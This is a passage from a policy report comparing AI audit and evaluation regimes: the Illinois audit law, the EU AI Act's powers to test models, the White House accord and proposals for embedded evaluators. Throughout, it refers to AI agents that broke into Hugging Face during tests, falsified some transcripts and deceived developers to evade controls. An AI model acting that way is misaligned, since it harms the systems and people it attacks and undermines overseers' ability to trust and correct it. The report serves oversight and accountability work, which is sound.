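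Even so, the act prevents a developer from narrowing the audit as OpenAI narrowed METR's investigation. OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its handling of the Hugging Face incident. An Illinois auditor could ask whether staff had followed the company's published procedures when they saw the warnings in June and July. The auditor could also check whether the company kept its promises about outside testing. If its framework said that evaluators would get four weeks with each new model, giving them three days would be a deviation.

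The audit does not cover Section 15, which contains the duty to report serious incidents to the state. This looks like an oversight, because the act lets developers follow an equivalent federal regime instead only if Illinois approves it and it requires audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar provisions but do not require the federal regime to include audits. Congress could also override the Illinois law altogether.

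### Who may be the auditor

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the results. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the act does not define the term. The ban presumably covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is unclear whether it covers a firm that also sells the developer advice, or an organisation like METR that accepts free use of the developer's models. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU's limits on selling other services to an audited platform or keeping the same client for many years, or of Gujarat's random assignment of auditors and repeat checks.

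An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify through the specialists it works with. No state body licenses or approves auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. The attorney general could later dispute that judgment in court.

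### Access to "all materials reasonably necessary"

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The unredacted versions alone are valuable because they would let an auditor compare the public and private versions of a risk report without the developer's permission. METR needed Anthropic's permission to make that comparison.

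The act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. It also does not define "materials", so it is unclear whether the auditor may test the model or only read about it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that safeguards will block 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor could check that the developer's test results show 95%, or send the model new requests. The developer would argue that its records are enough for checking compliance. The auditor could reply that the records might be wrong, and that nobody can confirm a promise about a model's behaviour without observing that behaviour.

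The act's wording slightly favours the developer. It lets the developer restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to work on its premises, which are rules for reading confidential files. But the phrase "including, but not limited to" leaves room for more, and Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, expects audits to include checking whether safeguards work. In the terms used by Casper and colleagues, the act gives auditors a strong claim to outside-the-box access, but their claim even to black-box access is uncertain. The act does not specify how many queries or how much computing power an auditor needs, although Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to do so. It also does not mention interviews with staff, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to answer their auditors' questions.

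Companies may also withhold documents by claiming legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege. A company might claim, for example, that its internal safety reviews are privileged because its lawyers commissioned them. The act does not mention such claims.

A developer could use security rules to limit an audit without refusing access. It could let the auditor read thousands of pages but forbid notes, which would make it hard for the auditor to support a finding months later and for anyone else to check it. Such rules must serve to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the act does not say that they must leave the auditor able to do the work. Latham & Watkins advise developers to write these rules into auditors' contracts well in advance. An auditor who objects to them then can lose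 the job before the audit begins.

If a developer refuses access during the audit, the auditor's best response is to record the refusal in the report. Section 10 requires the developer to give access, so the auditor must report a serious refusal as a deviation from the law. The auditor could also resign, but the developer could hire someone else, and the act does not require it to tell the state why the first auditor left. Going to the attorney general would be riskier, because the developer may impose confidentiality rules and the act's whistleblower protections are for employees. No official can rule quickly on the dispute the way national regulators rule on researchers' requests under the Digital Services Act.

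### What goes into the report and who reads it

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements where relevant, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

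The act does not define "substantially complied". If a developer promised outside tests before every release but skipped them for one model out of ten, one auditor might find substantial compliance with a single deviation, while another might find a failure because the untested model was the most dangerous. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty, which gives readers more to compare. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed the standards usually known by that name for checking companies' accounts. No equivalent exists for deciding whether a developer has managed catastrophic risk properly.

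The developer then has 30 days to put a redacted copy on its website, along with a short summary of the findings. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The developer sends only the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the same redactions apply even if they ask for access. The European Commission, however, receives the full text of platform audits. The act exempts any unredacted reports that Illinois officials hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through lawsuits. Developers must keep the full version while the model is in use and for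 five years afterwards, so it should be available if a court orders them to hand it over.

The act's most serious weakness is that a developer could call evidence a trade secret and cut as much from an Illinois audit as Anthropic cut from METR's November report. The attorney general would then know little more than the public. METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but Illinois auditors have no such right unless they can get it into their contracts.

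### What a developer risks

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement that the act forbids, and breaking the company's own framework. An unfavourable audit does not automatically bring a penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence of a violation.

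These fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of turnover. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in a brief investigation of one incident, so a thorough audit could cost more than a first fine for skipping it. A prominent developer would probably still hire an auditor, because openly breaking the law would damage its reputation. The low fines matter more when a violation is hard to detect, such as when a company withholds a document the auditor does not know about.

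Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Audits could therefore have more power over developers than the fines alone, since someone injured by a model might use a published deviation in a claim under another law. The legal risk also gives developers a reason to redact heavily and to prefer auditors who write cautiously. Cooley says audits may also help developers by revealing weaknesses before they cause harm and by leading customers and investors to trust them more.

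### Whether enough auditors exist

Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and independence to shrink the pool of potential auditors considerably at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028.

A July 2025 version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have required yearly audits from 2030. In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that waiting until then would give a "nascent industry" time to grow. Lawmakers later dropped the requirement. Illinois has allowed two years less, but it does not need a large auditing industry, because few companies meet both thresholds. The harder problem is that these companies compete and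 may not want to share an auditor, which could leave each with only one or two acceptable candidates. Auditors would also have so few possible clients that they would find it hard to offend any of them.

Supporters compare AI auditors to accountants. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that audit firms risk their reputations, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the argument, because Andersen had a great reputation to protect and approved the accounts anyway. Accountants also have detailed standards and professional bodies that can discipline them, which AI auditors mostly lack.

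A stronger argument for the law is that without audits, officials would have to rely on what companies say about themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification, California would be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. A company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, and officials may learn of this only from a whistleblower or a disaster. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said before signing it that the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability".

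Industry's main objection is that lawmakers are writing rules for AI auditors before the profession is established. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called a California bill to register auditors "premature", according to Citizen Portal, because no objective standards existed for judging their work. She warned that a registry would "breed distrust" if it included bad auditors. The objection is stronger against the Illinois law, which requires audits without even a registry. But few firms will invest in learning to audit frontier developers until those developers have to hire them, so a mature profession might never develop without a requirement.

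### Audit rules in other states

Other states have so far prepared for audits or studied them without requiring any of frontier developers:

| Law | Audits | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Not required | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for approving auditors by 2028 | None | Signed September 2026 |
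| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | None | Signed September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Feasibility study only | None | In force since July 2026 |

California's two new laws deal with the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to hire one. Under an earlier draft, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these organizations had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in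 a lawsuit over harm.

California's AB 1405 will make it illegal for unregistered auditors to sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law. Some of its rules would fill gaps in the Illinois law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors cannot check their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must also report any material gaps in their access and keep the evidence for their findings for ten years, which would be difficult if a developer forbade them to copy anything. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards. The agency can remove an auditor for misconduct, but registration does not certify the auditor's competence. The law appears to cover only audits under California's laws, so an Illinois auditor may not have to register.

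New York dropped an audit requirement from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But the state did create a specialist office in its financial regulator that can make rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a study of whether the state should create a framework for verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition expects the study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027.

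Without audits, officials in California and New York depend heavily on companies to report their own incidents, and the definition of an incident can be narrow. California and Illinois both count four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
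- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer whose weights were stolen would have to report the theft under the first category only if somebody had been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified either, since nobody is known to have been injured. A state could have tried to use the fourth category, because agents falsified some of their transcripts and the test was about hacking rather than deception. But it would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could have disputed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A shorter deadline like Illinois's would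 not achieve this if the company can decide that it has nothing to report.

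## The EU AI Act's powers of access to general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can question developers of general-purpose models directly and examine their models, whereas Illinois officials will normally see only what a developer leaves in its audit report. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and uses them through a department called the AI Office. The act's rules for such models had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until that date.

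### From a question to a fine

Three articles of the act contain the main powers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act, left them unchanged. The Commission can take up to six steps:

1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the act requires the company to draw up, and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
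3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It must either have too little information to judge compliance or be investigating a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert.
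4. The Commission tells the company what access to provide and by when. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing.
5. The Commission can order the company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, said a spokesman quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
6. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

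The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for breaking the act's safety rules, so a provider cannot lower it by refusing access to hide a violation. The Commission can request information and test a model before formally opening a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation.

### How far inside a model the Commission can look

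Article 92 allows access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes clear that the Commission may ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. The Commission may also inspect and change the system's state while testing it. Its access can include everything the company's own employees can access.

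The regulation also addresses some of the problems that Goyal and colleagues studied. The Commission can specify how fast the system must respond and how many requests it must handle, and the company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the tests, which makes it harder for the company to recognise the testers' questions and prepare better answers. An evaluator with the weights and access to the hosting system could also check that the tested model is the one the public uses.

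But these rules cover only access to the model. To get internal messages, incident records and training documents, the Commission has to send requests under Article 91 and rely on the company's staff to find the right material. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR left out most of the attack on Hugging Face, even though the company was cooperating. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing staff or searching a company's offices.

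The Commission chooses the outside experts from a public call, a standing list or the scientific panel. The company can object to an expert's independence or competence but has no veto. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against METR and Apollo Research, since the people with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it through agreements with developers.

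### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they dealt with outside safety recommendations. She did not name the companies, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she confirmed they included some developers of the most advanced models.

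The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon became the main test of the new powers. The AI Office questioned both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

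Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used its power to examine a model.

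Some legal experts doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. If the exemption covers the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the Commission may have no more right to query that model than METR's team had.

### When developers must bring in outside evaluators

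The act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the detailed commitments on outside evaluators are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. With two exceptions, signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model for these risks before releasing it.

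One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A company might use this exception for a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model can be any that was on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, even one that outsiders never tested, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe.

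The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Evaluators who do get in should receive:

- suitable access to the model, which may include its activations, gradients, word probabilities and reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards
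- relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests
- enough computing power and engineering help to run long tests, repeat them and fix bugs.

This comes close to the access that Casper and colleagues recommend, although the words "as appropriate" leave the company room to give less. The company also needs permission to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers. It still chooses the evaluators, but they must be financially independent of it and reach their conclusions free from its control.

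The AI Office receives the company's risk report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The company must include any available reports from its evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. The public may get only a summary. A bad finding does not block a release, because the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. It only has to explain to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators influenced its decision.

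### A promise to researchers after release

Once a model is on the market, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's reasoning, its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Like the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed, this promise covers account bans as well as lawsuits. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except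 in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

The promise seems to protect only evaluators the company has accepted, so a researcher who tests a chatbot through her own account, without having applied or after being rejected, probably cannot rely on it.

### Who signed and what it changes

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Meta refused to sign, and that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

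Meta still has to obey the act, and the Commission can demand its documents and test its models, as it can with OpenAI. But Meta has to show in some other way that it manages systemic risks properly. The Commission probably could not fine Meta solely for using no outside evaluators, though it could decide that Meta's own tests were inadequate.

Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply, but the Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission must take a company's promises under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

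### Whether signatories have kept their promises

Companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office and not to the public, so a company could have used one of the exceptions without outsiders knowing. The Commission asked questions about evaluators' access in August, which suggests that it did not know enough either, and it has not published the answers.

METR's four weeks with GPT-5 match the Code's 20 business days, but OpenAI's power to approve the report fits poorly with the Code's provision that evaluators should control the publication of their findings. Apollo's shorter time with Claude Opus 4.6 does not prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because the Code gives 20 days only as an example and other evaluators may have had longer. Still, the very short testing periods that Brundage and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 came months after the big developers had signed the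 Code.

### What a regulator can do that an auditor cannot

Auditors in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act need someone else to act on a refusal or a negative finding. Under the AI Act, the Commission can both demand the material and fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, while the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. The Commission also does not need an invitation to test the company's next model, so it has less reason than METR to stay on good terms with the company.

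Private evaluators can be quicker and more open than the Commission. METR and Redwood Research published their findings five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, while the Commission was still reading companies' answers after more than four months. Experts the Commission appoints must keep what they learn confidential, and neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. A regulator may also hesitate for political reasons. The US government has criticised the Code and already opposes the Commission's fine on X.

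### Too many exceptions or too much access

Critics who want stronger rules object that developers still decide too much for themselves. According to The Decoder, the first draft of the Code called for independent expert testing before release, by both the AI Office and other evaluators. In the final version, the AI Office has no routine role in testing, and the two exceptions let companies avoid outside evaluators.

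The exception for similarly safe models is fairly narrow for flagship models, which companies usually release to beat their predecessors on benchmarks. But it could widen over time. Once the company has assessed a model with a "minor" gain and reported to the AI Office, that model can become the reference for the next one, so several small gains could add up to a large one without an outside test. The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse, because the company judges whether applicants are qualified and could offer terms that good evaluators would refuse. The company has to justify using either exception to the AI Office, so preventing abuse depends largely on how closely officials read the justification.

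Uuk describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to become able to check these claims, including test results and the computing power used in training, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but one appointment will not give it enough staff to examine several developers' models at once.

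Developers, by contrast, worry that the Code asks them to give up computing power, engineers' time and weeks before a launch, while competitors who have not signed can look for cheaper ways to comply. Access to weights and source code also exposes developers' most valuable secrets. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to see a model's internals, but also discusses technical safeguards to protect the developer's data during remote tests.

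The implementing regulation requires experts to keep secrets and maintain proper security, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The regulation also allows the Commission to disable logs, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Disabling logs could weaken security. If an attacker stole an expert's credentials, as someone stole one of METR's access keys, the developer might have no record of what the attacker did. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log and letting the developer see it after the evaluation.

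## The White House accord, the federal bills and evaluators placed inside companies

Congress has given no American agency powers like the European Commission's, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord.

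### What the six companies promised

The accord is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
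- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

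| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up the internal team, appoint the outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to have the board committee meet to check compliance |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The auditor could use that month to point out gaps in a draft, but it would then be applying standards it had helped to write. The schedule also sets no date for finishing an audit, so the board committee may review compliance before the auditor has found anything.

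The auditor's job is unclear too. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In a December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could take the accord's wording to mean a single review of its documents and the statement's wording to mean repeated tests of its models. Accountants would be better suited to the review and a group like METR to the tests. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, names an auditor chosen by any of the six companies.

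### What the accord leaves open

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

The commitments that Mascellino and Stan describe don't give the auditor a right to see particular material or require the company to publish the report. Without breaking them, a company could hire the consultants who designed its controls and ask them to examine one safeguard on one model. It could also forbid them to publish anything and give them until 2028 to finish.

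A careful auditor may also lose business under such loose terms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both writers have a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter entry rules would shut out some of their competitors. But plants in Gujarat paid much less for audits than proper measurements cost, so the worry about undercutting is reasonable.

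The companies will decide much of the missing detail themselves. They agreed in September to meet regularly to set safety standards. Faisal says the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members prefer to give assessors the minimum information necessary. The December statement promises controls for "critical areas" without defining them. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but the companies could reasonably disagree about what else to include. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement among experts about the key risks or how they might arise.

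A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and so would be a natural choice to act against a developer that advertised an audit it never had. State law could also give the promises some force, because a developer that wrote the audit into the safety framework that Illinois requires could be fined for not carrying it out.

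Trump defended self-policing partly on the ground that the models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to get into. Outsiders have already found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that the companies then fixed, though complexity is a good reason to choose auditors carefully and give them time. A better argument for the accord is speed, since it calls for auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and the accord itself says that making the measures law may eventually make sense.

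Companies have made other voluntary offers. In September, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI proposed a system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI, called such steps good but said "it's only based on their goodwill".

### Four proposals for federal law

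Trump opposes federal legislation, and Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technical progress made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Members of Congress had still put forward three major proposals by early December, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

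The three proposals differ in how they would control developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but evaluators would have no fixed federal minimum to test it against.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

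Anthropic circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The proposal would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it is unclear whether the Illinois audit requirement would survive.

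An auditor's power would depend heavily on whether a company must show that its model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. In October, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence because it could not confidently rule out misalignment. A regulator that had to approve a model could respond to such a finding by delaying the release until the company provided better evidence. The same finding would be of little use to a government lawyer trying to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. If approval were required, a company that refused auditors access would also delay its own product, whereas under Anthropic's proposal a refusal could leave the government without the evidence it needed.

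Approval has drawbacks, though. A small agency could hold up harmless models for months, and Ireland's media regulator has shown how quickly one office can become a bottleneck. An administration could also use the power against companies it dislikes, and the Pentagon and Anthropic are already in a dispute. A court would give a developer some protection.

The agency's independence is a practical concern because all three congressional proposals rely on the Commerce Department. The department's existing AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not prove that anyone changed a test result, but a developer could plausibly call a bad finding political,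 and the public would have reason to doubt a good one.

A rule that applies only at release would also come too late for some risks. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased model. To examine such a model, an evaluator would need to be at the company while its staff were using it.

### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, with continuing access, rather than coming in for a single test. The SAFE AI Act would give this job to government staff. METR's placement at Anthropic is a private version of this arrangement.

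Evaluators who stay at a company can look into warnings while there is still time to act on them. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball writes that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the tests went ahead without proper security checks. Those decisions fell outside the scope of METR and Redwood Research's investigation. An evaluator with access to staff discussions might have seen the concerns at the time and asked to see the security plan before the tests began.

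Continuing access would also make it harder for a company to control which evidence auditors see. METR's team at OpenAI needed a second visit to find out how much its first transcripts left out. A resident team could search the logs itself and would already know which systems stored them. It could also test a model before an incident led the company to restrict access to it, and check months later whether a promised fix had worked.

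None of this guarantees that anyone outside the company will learn what the evaluators found, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed. A government evaluator could take its findings to a regulator with the power to block the model. In an emergency, that would matter more than publication. But if the regulator kept everything secret, other scientists could not check its judgment.

The main danger is that resident evaluators come to share the company's view. They would learn how a system works from the people who built it, eat lunch with them and depend on their help to find things. If everyone there has lived with a monitoring gap for a year, an evaluator may stop seeing it as urgent. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is among AI evaluators. But after only six days at OpenAI, METR's investigators admitted to a related pressure, the wish not to discourage future invitations.

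Moving evaluators between companies would limit these attachments, but it would take time and put trade secrets at greater risk. Alternatively, a second team based outside the company could review the resident team's evidence and conclusions. The second team would know less about the company but could ask why everyone had accepted the gap in the monitoring.

It also matters who can end the placement. Unlike METR at Anthropic, evaluators placed by law would not depend on the company's goodwill, but their superiors in government might want a particular answer.

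### Who can be trusted as an auditor

The best-known evaluators face criticism over two kinds of ties, which might bias their findings in opposite directions. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Many people in it worry about an AI catastrophe, and an evaluator with that worry might exaggerate a danger. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. That closeness might lead an evaluator to downplay a danger.

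METR's published work does not clearly support either accusation. It has repeatedly judged the catastrophic risk from current models to be low, which an organisation determined to raise the alarm would be unlikely to do. It has also harshly criticised evidence from a company it depends on for access. Still, bias can affect which questions an evaluator asks and how it words the answers, and readers can't easily detect that from the conclusions.

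The complaints about personal ties are more specific. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. That timing answers the charge that Christiano sat on the board during the investigation, but it does not show when he and OpenAI began discussing the appointment. METR has also pointed out that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Separately, an Anthropic employee has left the company to work at METR.

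AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a good reason to hire former employees, who know where problems are likely to be, but a weaker reason to assign them to their former employer or to a company where they have family, because someone else on the team could do that job.

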